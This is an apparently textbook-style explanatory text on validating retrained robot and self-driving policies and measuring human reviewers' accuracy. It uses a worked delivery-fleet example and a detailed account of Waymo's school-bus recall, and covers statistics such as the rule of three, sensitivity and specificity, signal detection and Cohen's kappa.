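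A policy trained on all the old data can keep making the old choice after the right answer has changed. Suppose the delivery company has 20,000 recordings of parcels left in lobbies, made before the building manager banned the practice. Experts now add 300 corrections in which they take the parcel upstairs. If the images look the same, only 1.5% of the examples follow the new rule, and the policy will keep leaving parcels in the lobby. Engineers have to remove the old recordings for that building or give the policy an extra input that shows which rule applies.

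## Checking a corrected model before and after release

A retrained policy may still have the old fault or have picked up a new one. Engineers start with checks that can do no harm. They replay the original failure, try new variations of it and rerun a fixed set of old cases. They then run the new model alongside the current one without acting on its outputs, and finally release it to a few machines.

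Suppose one delivery in ten passes a certain kind of high kerb, and the robots fall off it 5% of the time. These falls account for 50 of the fleet's 200 weekly failures. Engineers have retrained the policy on the experts' corrections.

### Replaying the failure and varying it

Engineers restart a recorded run in a simulator just before the robot fell and let the new policy take over. They should do the same with the old policy. If the old policy no longer falls, the simulation does not reproduce the fault, and a good result for the new policy is not evidence that the correction worked. One replay is too few for a policy that acts a little differently each time. If the old policy falls in 30% of replays, it will get through three in a row without falling about a third of the time, but nine in a row only 4% of the time.

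Experts judge whether the new behaviour is acceptable. The robot must deliver the parcel as well as avoid a fall, so waiting at the kerb until its battery runs out is a failure.

A clean replay is weak evidence that the correction worked, because engineers have usually trained the policy on that recording. The policy may have learned to brake beside a green door in the recording instead of learning to brake at kerbs. The next test therefore uses situations that were not in its training data, such as other kerbs, wet pavements and heavier parcels. Before seeing any results, experts decide which variations could occur and what the robot should do in each. They should include situations where braking would be wrong, such as a painted line that looks like a kerb, to catch a policy that has become too cautious.

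Engineers should split training and test data by place and day. A camera records many images a second, so splitting individual images at random puts a near-copy of almost every test image in the training set. Engineers can avoid this by keeping every recording of certain kerbs out of training.

Test cases also lose their value if engineers keep using them to choose between models. Suppose they train 20 versions that all fail 2% of the time and test each on 200 unseen runs. If the results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one version fails no more than once and so appears to have a failure rate of 0.5% or less. The engineers need fresh runs to confirm the version they pick.

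### Rerunning old cases

Engineers use a regression test to find out whether the retraining broke anything else. They run the original and retrained models on a fixed set of old cases, which should include past severe failures and a broad sample of ordinary work.

Pass totals can hide new faults. Suppose the old policy passes 1,960 of 2,000 cases and the new one passes 1,968. The new policy may have fixed 20 cases and broken 12 others. If all 12 involve opening gates, the company has fixed one fault and introduced another. The overall gain is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce 20 or more improvements among 32 changes about 11% of the time.

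Experts need to watch only the 32 cases whose result changed. They judge whether each change is real and how serious it is, because one new collision can outweigh many smoother deliveries. They also have to update old cases when the rules change. Otherwise, a lobby delivery from before the building manager's ban would count against a policy that now behaves correctly.

### How many clean runs are enough

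Suppose the new policy then completes $n$ runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For a small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim that the policy fails less than 0.1% of the time, the company needs about 3,000 clean runs. A few failures make the requirement longer:

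| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Runs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

The company has to choose the number of runs before testing starts. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 5% chance of completing a given 3,000 runs without a failure, so a company that restarts the count after each failure will eventually reach 3,000 without improving the policy. If expert reviewers catch only 90% of failures, the company needs them to pass about 3,300 consecutive runs instead of 3,000.

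Similar runs count for less than independent ones. If a robot passes the same kerb 30 times in the same light, the later passes add little to the first. For $n$ runs in groups of $m$, a rough estimate of the number of independent runs they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. Take 3,000 runs made up of 30 passes at each of 100 kerbs. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 190 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. In a simulator that repeats itself exactly, the correlation is 1 and the 3,000 runs are worth only 100.

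Clean runs are also evidence only about the software version that produced them. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. The release with the school-bus fault followed in August. The self-driving safety researcher Phil Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, the safety of earlier miles on different software clearly did not predict them.

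### Running the new model silently

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new model receives live sensor data and calculates what it would do, but the current model stays in control. The fleet passes the high kerbs about 1,000 times a week, so three weeks give about 3,000 encounters without risking a fall caused by the new model.

A computer records the runs on which the two models would act differently. If they differ on 3% of runs, the experts have 300 runs a week to judge, which is within the 400 they can review. The experts see both proposed actions without knowing which model produced which, and decide which is better and whether either is unacceptable. They should also check some runs on which the models agree, because both may be wrong.

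Silent running is an open-loop test, so it cannot reveal compounding error. It can also end too early to test a fix. In the Waymo fault, cars moved off before a school bus had finished loading. If the model in control drives away, the silent model may have proposed to stay, but there is no way to tell whether it would have waited until the stop arm retracted. The test is more informative when the model in control keeps the car stopped, because a proposal by the silent model to drive off shows up immediately.

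### Releasing to a few machines

Next, the company installs the new model on ten of its 200 robots, while the others keep using the old one at the same depots. The ten make about 500 runs a week, few enough for the experts to review nearly all of them. The experts now judge the whole run, including effects that earlier checks could not show, such as pedestrians stepping into the road to get round a hesitant robot.

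Together, these ten robots pass a high kerb about 50 times a week. If they still fell 5% of the time, 59 passes without a fall would be unlikely, so just over a week without a fall is enough to show an improvement. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 60 weeks without a fall. The company can shorten the test by sending the robots to routes with more of these kerbs, or it can release the model more widely while making a weaker claim about the fall rate.

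The team releasing the model should write down the conditions for withdrawing it before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. For example, any collision with a person could stop the release the same day, and two falls at high kerbs in a week could lead to the model's withdrawal. The second condition would be met in 72% of weeks if nothing had improved, but in only 0.1% of weeks if the fall rate had dropped to one in 1,000. Experts decide whether an event meets a condition, preferably without the engineers who built the fix.

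Going back to the old model restores the old fault, so a company may have to limit where or when its machines work until it has a better fix. After a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in April 2026, the company told NHTSA that it had given all the affected cars an interim remedy.

### Waymo's school-bus fix

Waymo's software change for school buses passed the company's validation in autumn 2025, yet its cars went on passing stopped buses.

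The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened its inquiry on 17 October 2025 after a news story about a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta. On 22 September, the car had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of it, near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Atlanta case led the Austin school district to search its bus-camera recordings. The district's bus drivers had not reported any such incidents.

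FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras had recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the August software release, and its recall filing does not explain the other seven. Some of them may have had a different cause. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, three months before that release, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The fault in the recall made cars that had stopped or were stopping set off too soon, but the Austin district's transport director told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all. A fix for setting off too soon could pass every replay without correcting the failure to stop.

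In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo reports a "successful validation" but does not describe the tests. The update included other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which makes it hard to tell what each change achieved. Waymo had installed the update by 17 November, so the recall of 3,067 vehicles it filed on 10 December required no further work on the cars.

On 20 November, before the recall, the district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. The district's assistant police chief told The Texas Tribune (2026) that company officials had at first denied that the cars endangered students. Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

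Waymo brought two cars to its December data-collection session with seven of the district's buses. The district's transport director called the session a test of the software, but Waymo could not use the recordings it trained on to check whether the training had worked. The session would also have been a small test. If a car always behaved the same way towards the same bus, a perfect record with all seven buses would still leave an upper limit of 35% on the failure rate.

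#### What happened after the update

The district listed four violations after the update was complete. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* adds one on 1 December 2025, and the NTSB adds another on 14 January 2026. These six and the first 19 make 25, the number of tickets that The Texas Tribune reported on 9 March.

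| Period | Length | Violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 12 weeks | 19 |
| 17 November 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 8 weeks | 6 |
| 15 January to 9 March 2026 | 8 weeks | 0 |

Waymo claimed "material improvement in our performance since our software update" in a statement to The Independent for *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. The weekly number of violations roughly halved at first. But the later period included school holidays, and even ignoring the holidays, chance would produce a drop this large about 7% of the time. The eight weeks without a ticket are better evidence of improvement, but they do not show whether it came from the software, better answers by remote assistants or fewer cars near school buses.

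Of the six later violations, only the one on 12 January has a published explanation, which is that the remote assistant gave a wrong answer. Retraining the driving policy would not correct that mistake. The 19 December incident looks more like a software error, because video showed the car slowing but not fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

NHTSA's second inquiry, into whether the remedy was adequate, covers 2,895 cars. Its filing is dated 6 November 2026, three days before the announcement, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update, but only 6 of the 25 in Austin did. Many of the post-update incidents therefore probably happened in other cities or did not lead to a ticket. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

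The update may have had an effect even though most incidents came after it, because the later period is longer. If 40% of incidents came in two months of school before the update and 60% in six months after it, the monthly rate would have halved. A proper comparison needs the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA had asked Waymo for that figure, along with software versions, test results and the rules for grounding the fleet, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

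Without the figure, outsiders cannot determine whether the cars do better than people. Waymo's safety chief called their record around school buses superior to that of human drivers, while Koopman roughly estimates that they commit perhaps ten times as many violations. Waymo reports no citations since March, but citations depend on how each city detects violations. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, whereas Atlanta relied on people noticing the cars.

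### Rules on monitoring and reporting

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act leaves most requirements for cars to the EU's vehicle-approval law.

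UN Regulation No. 157, on cars that keep their lane automatically, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-related incidents in service and report critical ones to the approval authority. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which extends in-service monitoring and reporting to driverless vehicles. The United States does not take part in this approval system.

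In the United States, an NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. After a Waymo car hit the student in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026). The order covers crashes, so it does not require companies to report a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything.

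## Measuring the reviewers' accuracy

The company uses its experts' verdicts to set off alarms, retrain the policy and approve releases, so it has to test its reviewers as well as its robots.

### Correcting the failure rate for reviewers' errors

If $p$ is the true failure rate, Se the reviewers' sensitivity and Sp their specificity, the share of runs they mark as failures is

$$a = p\,\text{Se} + (1-p)(1-\text{Sp}).$$

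The failure rate that reviewers report includes both the failures they catch and their false alarms. If reviewers have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%, a delivery fleet with a true failure rate of 2% appears to fail 2.7% of the time. If specificity falls to 98%, the apparent rate rises to 3.7%, even though the true rate hasn't changed.

Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

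$$p = \frac{a + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

For the first case, this gives (0.0268 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.99 − 1), or 2%. But the correction needs current figures. If specificity had fallen to 98% and an analyst still assumed 99%, the result would be 3.2%.

When failures are rare, an error in the assumed specificity affects the corrected rate more than an error in the assumed sensitivity. In this example, a one-point error in specificity changes the corrected rate by about 1.2 points, while a five-point error in sensitivity changes it by about 0.1. Sensitivity still matters because it determines how many failures the engineers hear about.

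The correction also makes the weekly estimate less precise. With 400 audited runs, its standard error is 0.96 percentage points even if the analyst knows both error rates exactly, compared with 0.70 if the reviewers made no errors.

### Making and hiding seeded cases

A seeded case is a run with a known correct verdict that the company places among ordinary work to test the reviewer. To estimate a sensitivity near 85% to within five points, with 95% confidence, the company needs

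$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

seeded failures. That many would measure the team's average. To measure each of four reviewers as precisely, the company needs 196 verdicts on seeded failures from each of them. With 49 each, the margin would be ten points.

The most readily available test cases for reviewers are old failures that several people have confirmed. These tend to be too easy to spot, because somebody noticed them the first time. Failures that customers reported are useful because reviewers may have missed them. Engineers can also stage failures with a real robot, for example by having it deliver a parcel to the house next door. The person who decides the correct verdict should use evidence that the reviewer will not see, such as the customer's photograph of the parcel.

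A reviewer must not be able to recognise a seeded case. Snow in a recording shown in July or an old software version on the screen would reveal it. Seeded cases should arrive at unpredictable moments, and the company should retire them before reviewers remember them. Some should be good runs that look suspicious, such as a robot waiting for a dog to pass, so that a reviewer couldn't do well by failing anything odd.

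Seeded failures also need to be as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of obvious failures and 70% of subtle ones, and 60% of real failures are obvious. Their true sensitivity is then 85%, but if 90% of the seeded failures are obvious, the test will estimate it at 92.5%. An analyst can correct this by weighting the result for each type of failure by that type's share of real failures, if the company knows those shares.

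Adding seeded failures only as often as real ones occur makes the test slow. Adding 8 to each week's 400 audited runs raises the share of failures that reviewers see from 2% to about 4%, and reaching 196 seeded failures takes 25 weeks. Adding 40 a week shortens this to five weeks, but then 11% of the runs are failures, and reviewers may behave differently when failures are that common.

Measuring specificity takes more cases, about 1,500 good runs for a margin of half a percentage point around 99%. Routine reviews can supply them. An adjudicator who rechecks every failure verdict for ten weeks would review about 107 of 4,000 recordings and find around 39 false alarms. This measures specificity to within about 0.3 points, as long as the adjudicator is right.

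### False threats in airport baggage

Many airports already test their baggage screeners with seeded cases. In threat image projection, software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback that real work hardly ever provides. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

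Screeners at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied detected 88% of the false threats, but the researchers think this probably overstates how well the screeners would detect real ones. They had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the merged images and, after adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, found that 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

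*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, compared with 12% at this airport. Differences between the tests could explain much of that gap, but the gap still shows why a company should not treat a reviewer's score on seeded cases as their detection rate for real failures.

The scores are more dependable for comparing people, since screeners who detected more false threats also did better in a separate certification test. To make the images more realistic, Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest putting more of the threats in bags, but keeping some in trays so that screeners still look there. Similarly, if every seeded delivery failure happened at an apartment block, reviewers might start to skim the runs to street doors.

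A minimum score can also penalise good reviewers by chance. Suppose a company requires 80% and tests each reviewer on 25 seeded failures a month. A reviewer who catches 88% in the long run has a 7% chance of scoring below 80% in any month, and will probably do so at least once a year. The company should combine several months of results before it acts.

### Why people miss rare failures

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed drivers third-of-a-second dashcam clips and asked whether they saw a hazard that needed an immediate response. After each answer, the screen showed whether it was correct. The 16 participants missed 18.2% of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when only 4% did. Their false-alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%.

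In another of their experiments, a new group missed 36.6% of hazards when 10% of clips contained one and 56.9% when 1% did. Half of the group had read a warning about this effect and an instruction to look out for rare hazards, but this made no significant difference.

People also miss severe hazards more often when hazards are rare. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) combined these results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. Even in the most dangerous quarter of the hazard clips, participants missed hazards at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. When participants could change their answers, the effect in that quarter was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance, so some of the misses may have been slips of the finger.

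These miss rates do not apply directly to recorded runs, because a log reviewer can rewind. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained officers also miss rare targets, so training does not remove the problem.

Feedback changes how much more often people miss rare hazards than common ones. When Kosovicheva and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers, participants missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference that could be chance. With feedback only on misses, they missed 25.6% of rare hazards and 16.1% of common ones. Participants who hear about every answer learn that "hazard" is usually wrong, which may make them slower to say it. This suggests telling reviewers which seeded failures they missed, though those cases are then no longer secret.

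### Separating ability from willingness to raise an alarm

A reviewer who catches more failures may have become better at telling good runs from bad, or may just be marking more runs as failures. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each run gives the reviewer some evidence that something went wrong, and that the reviewer marks a failure when the evidence exceeds a personal threshold. Failures give more of this evidence on average, but some good runs give more than some failures do.

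The distance between the two averages, $d'$, measures ability. The position of the threshold, the criterion $c$, measures willingness:

$$d' = z(\text{Se}) - z(1-\text{Sp}),\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{Se}) + z(1-\text{Sp})\right].$$

Here $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.85)=1.04$. A reviewer with a higher $c$ is more inclined to pass runs.

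| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ability, $d'$ | Criterion, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | 85% | 99% | 3.36 | 0.65 |
| More willing to mark failures | 90.5% | 98% | 3.36 | 0.37 |
| Less able | 85% | 98% | 3.09 | 0.51 |

In both of the lower rows, specificity has fallen to 98% and the fleet appears to fail about 3.7 or 3.8% of the time, but the remedies differ. A reviewer who has become more willing to mark failures needs a clearer standard, unless the company welcomes the change. A reviewer who has become less able to tell failures from successes may need rest, training or a better view of the run. The company can distinguish the two cases only if it tests both sensitivity and specificity.

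In the road-hazard experiment with full feedback, $c$ rose from 0.24 to 0.99 when hazards became rare, while $d'$ did not change significantly. People could still distinguish hazards about as well, but they needed more evidence to report one.

That can be a sensible response if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. With a failure rate of 2%, a reviewer with a $d'$ of 3.36 makes the fewest mistakes by passing 30% of failures and raising almost no false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer does best by passing only 11% of failures. The company therefore has to tell reviewers how serious each kind of mistake is.

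Seeding can make reviewers more willing to report rare targets. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the airport officers in the 2013 study did better during a period when banned objects were common, and that the improvement lasted after the objects became rare again. It is less clear whether reviewers' ability, measured by $d'$, also improves. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that such periods improved $d'$ in two studies and left it about the same in another.

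Chen and Howe also compared seeding with double review, using volunteers who searched for a faint letter T. Under double review, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. Under seeding, one person searched each image, and extra images that all contained a target raised the share with targets from 4% to 44%. Seeding made people more willing to report a target, but there was only weak evidence that it improved their ability. A second experiment, with blurred discs that resembled tumours, gave a similar result.

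Seeding also slowed people down in the letter experiment. They spent an average of 22.8 seconds before reporting that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double review. Part of the gain in detection may come from this extra care, so a company that adds seeded cases without allowing more time may not get that part of the gain.

### When two reviewers agree

Companies often have two people judge the same runs and report how often they agree. When nearly all runs are good, this figure is high even for mediocre reviewers. Suppose two reviewers, each with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%, judge 4,000 audited runs and make their errors independently:

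| | B marks a failure | B passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks a failure | 58 | 49 | 107 |
| A passes the run | 49 | 3,844 | 3,893 |
| Total | 107 | 3,893 | 4,000 |

They agree on 3,902 runs, or 97.6%. But two people who each marked 107 runs at random would agree on 94.8%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance, as a share of the most by which it could:

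$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.9755 - 0.9479}{1 - 0.9479} = 0.53.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If half the runs were failures, the same two reviewers would have a kappa of 0.72. Kappas are therefore comparable only between samples with similar failure rates.

Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose neither reviewer has heard about the ban on leaving parcels in the lobby, and 120 of the 4,000 runs break it. Both judge those runs by the old rule, so every number in the table, including kappa, stays the same. But the true number of failures has risen from 80 to 200, and each reviewer still catches only 68, so their sensitivity has fallen from 85% to 34%. Seeded cases labelled under the new rule would expose the problem.

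Reviewers can also miss the same failures because those failures are hard to see. *Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but tend to miss faint ones consistently. A second reviewer is therefore most useful for catching clearly visible failures. Chen and Howe cite an earlier baggage-search experiment in which two searchers together did no better than the one who missed fewer targets, because both tended to miss the same ones.

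Shared misses also cause a common method to underestimate how many failures nobody found. Suppose an adjudicator confirms that A and B each found 68 failures, including 58 that both found. B found 85% of A's failures, so B probably finds about 85% of all failures, which puts the total at 80. Now suppose there were 80 failures, but 10 happened outside the camera's view. If each reviewer found 68 of the other 70, they would have about 66 in common, and the same calculation would give a total of 70.

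### When a reviewer's accuracy changes

A reviewer's accuracy can change within a single session, as attention does in live supervision. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined records from 2,571 paid online workers who each labelled 200 small photographs. Eighteen of them were more than ten percentage points less accurate on the second hundred images than on the first. Nine of those 18 had passed the attention checks meant to catch careless workers.

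Under 1% of the workers had large drops in accuracy, and with so many workers, a few such drops would occur by chance. But some patterns were too marked to be chance. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered.

Mou and colleagues used three of these records to test learning to defer, in which software decides whether to answer a case itself or pass it to a person. The best rule is to pass on case $x$ at time $t$ when

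$$P_t(\text{expert is right}\mid x)\ \ge\ \max_y P(y\mid x),$$

where the right-hand side is the probability of the model's most likely answer. For example, if the model is 90% sure, it should ask an expert who is currently 95% accurate but not one who has tired to 85%. Earlier systems assumed that the expert's accuracy stayed the same. The new one learns how accuracy usually changes over a session and updates its estimate when it finds out whether the expert's recent answers were right.

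| Expert's accuracy during the session | Joint accuracy, fixed expert assumed | Joint accuracy, changes tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a sharp fall | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Short collapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Early rise, later decline, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% |

These figures come from simulated experts who followed the three workers' accuracy curves. When Mou and colleagues replayed the workers' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern, since withholding all information about the expert's results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. That information matters more when the expert departs from the pattern.

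The photographs showed everyday things such as cats, ships and trucks, and a wrong label put nobody in danger. For chest X-rays and hate speech, the study used simulated experts, and it exaggerated the radiologists' changes in accuracy to make the test harder. It therefore shows that accuracy can shift within a session, but not how much it shifts among people who review robots or cars.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that fatigue also affects trained experts. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also describe an analysis of 117,402 reports drafted by trainee radiologists. The differences between the drafts and the final versions grew over each working day but shrank around midday, probably because of the lunch break. This recovery was weaker towards the end of the week.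 The differences are only an indirect sign of error, because a supervisor may also change a report's wording.

The delivery company can look for fatigue by spreading seeded cases across each shift. If sensitivity falls from 85% in the first hour to 75% in the last, the company would detect the fall about 70% of the time with 196 seeded failures in each of those hours. Software should also assign the ordinary runs in random order. If more of the difficult runs come late in the shift, reviewers will seem to tire even when they don't.

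Mou and colleagues' system gives more cases to the model when the expert tires. The delivery company cannot let the policy it is checking judge itself, so a rested reviewer should take over. The company also has to keep testing the tired reviewer because, as Mou and colleagues point out, a system that rarely consults an expert cannot detect that the expert has recovered.

Accuracy differs between people as well as over time, as it did among the teleoperators who packed phones. Training can narrow such differences. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which screeners needed both initial and repeated computer-based training to reach and maintain a high detection rate. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes teaching novices to recognise 14 kinds of safe item instead of threats. Reviewers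 of delivery runs could similarly study many good runs so that unfamiliar kinds of failure stand out.

To check whether training worked, the company should test reviewers on seeded cases they did not see in training. It should count false alarms as well as misses. If reviewers lose pay or status only for misses, they can protect themselves by marking more runs as failures, and their sensitivity will rise even though their ability has not improved.

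## Measuring whether review makes the system more reliable

Accurate reviewers do not guarantee a more reliable fleet, because engineers may fail to act on a correct verdict, and an expert who takes over a run that was going well may make it fail. Review can prevent failures during a run, improve the next model or reveal drift sooner. A company can achieve one without the others, so each needs its own measure and comparison.

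| Effect | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Failures prevented during a run | Share of runs that fail | Similar runs with and without a call to an expert |
| A better next model | Failure rate of the retrained policy with nobody helping | Policies retrained at equal cost on other kinds of data |
| Drift caught sooner | Time from the start of a fault to its discovery | The same planted faults with and without experts |

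### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

In the example fleet, an alarm flags 500 of the week's 10,000 runs, and 120 of those would fail without help. Suppose an expert steps in during each flagged run. If the experts rescue 85% of the 120 failing runs, they prevent 102 failures. If they also spoil 2% of the 380 flagged runs that would have succeeded, for example by steering a robot off a kerb it would have avoided, they cause about 8. Weekly failures fall from 200 to about 106, or from 2% to 1.1% of runs.

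If $F$ flagged runs would fail and $S$ would succeed, and experts rescue a share $r$ of the first group and spoil a share $s$ of the second, the number of failures prevented is

$$rF - sS.$$

This reaches zero when $s = rF/S = 102/380$, so review does no good once experts spoil about 27% of the sound runs.

That margin shrinks quickly if the alarm is less selective. With FLOAT's error rates from the mug test, the fleet would make 1,875 calls a week, 156 of them for real failures, and the limit would be 7.7%. If experts intervened in all 10,000 runs, the limit would be 1.7%.

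Human error rates can come close even to 27%. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people packing phones by remote control succeeded only 75% of the time. If experts took over all 500 flagged runs and succeeded at that rate, they would rescue 90 runs that would otherwise have failed and spoil 95 that would otherwise have succeeded, leaving the fleet slightly worse off. Experts should therefore check whether a run needs help before taking over, and be able to report that it doesn't.

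The company also has to weigh failures by severity. Preventing 102 late parcels would not justify causing eight collisions with pedestrians.

A correction can fix one error and lead to another. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) measured both outcomes in AI systems that work through medical cases in stages. Across three sets of cases, detailed corrections resolved 67 to 79% of first errors, compared with 24% without intervention. But new, potentially harmful problems appeared after 28 to 33% of the corrections, compared with 16% without intervention. In a larger set of 236 errors from hospital cases, the share with new problems was 29% at the next stage and 45% within two stages. When an expert intervenes in a robot's run, the company should therefore wait until the run ends to judge it, since a robot lifted back onto the pavement may still go to the wrong door.

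### Comparing runs with and without help

When an expert rescues a run, nobody can know whether the robot would have recovered by itself. To estimate the effect of live help, a company has to compare runs with and without it, and some methods of comparison are much more reliable than others.

| Design, weakest first | What the company compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The fleet's failure rate before and after it introduces help | Other things change at the same time |
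| Replay | The same moment in a simulator, with and without an expert | The simulator or the choice of moments may be unrepresentative |
| Staggered introduction | Depots that have help and depots still waiting for it, in random order | There may be too few depots |
| Randomised review | Flagged runs that software randomly assigns to an expert or to no one | Experts may behave differently during the trial |

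A before-and-after comparison can show fewer failures even when the system is no more reliable. Companies often introduce expert review after a bad week. Suppose a company does so after 14 failures in 400 audited runs. If the true failure rate is still 2%, the next week's 400 audited runs will have 8 failures on average, a 43% drop that the experts didn't cause. New software, milder weather or easier routes can also lower the failure rate.

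Engineers can replay the same moment from a robot's run twice, once with the policy in control and once with an expert. Li and colleagues rebuilt such moments in simulation, using software that repeats the robot's recorded actions up to the point where the run went wrong and then hands over control. They kept only cases in which the robot's hand and the objects ended up within 2 millimetres of their original positions. Because engineers can see both outcomes for the same run, they can count the runs the expert rescued separately from those the expert spoiled, whereas a trial on real robots shows only the net effect.

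However, the choice of which moments to replay can bias the results. In one simulator, Li and colleagues started policies from states in which one of them had failed. The policies recovered from their own earlier failures only 15 to 20% of the time, while the best alternative policy recovered from the same states 58 to 70% of the time. Part of that gap probably comes from selection, since each state was chosen because a particular policy had failed there. A company that replays only its recorded failures will similarly exaggerate how much experts help, and will miss cases where they make a good run worse. It should replay a random sample of all flagged runs.

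The system also has to be tested with and without human review from the same starting moments. Li and colleagues tested their human operator on 50 scenarios and the policy alone on 200, so the difference between the two success rates does not measure how much the operator helped.

Staggered introduction uses the real fleet. If the company can train staff for four of its 20 depots each month, it can draw lots for the order and compare the depots that have help with those still waiting each month. A storm or a software update affects both groups. This design suits a company that wants to introduce help everywhere but cannot do it all at once.

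People's behaviour may change as they get used to a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a way to measure this in trials of software that advises people, such as doctors. The design randomly assigns people to have the advice throughout, never have it, or start or stop having it at different times. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 earlier trials and found that only 51 dealt with changing behaviour.

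The same design could test an alarm for operators who watch several robots. Suppose operators who have never had the alarm catch 60% of failures. Others catch 80% on their first day with it but 72% after three months, because they have stopped looking for trouble themselves. If the company then switches the alarm off, they catch 52%. A one-day trial would measure only the initial gain of 20 points, which Wang and Baiocchi would call the immediate effect. They would call the later loss of 8 points the habituation effect and the remaining gain of 12 points the global effect. Their skilling effect, the change in what people can do without the software after using it, is a loss of 8 points, from 60% to 52%.

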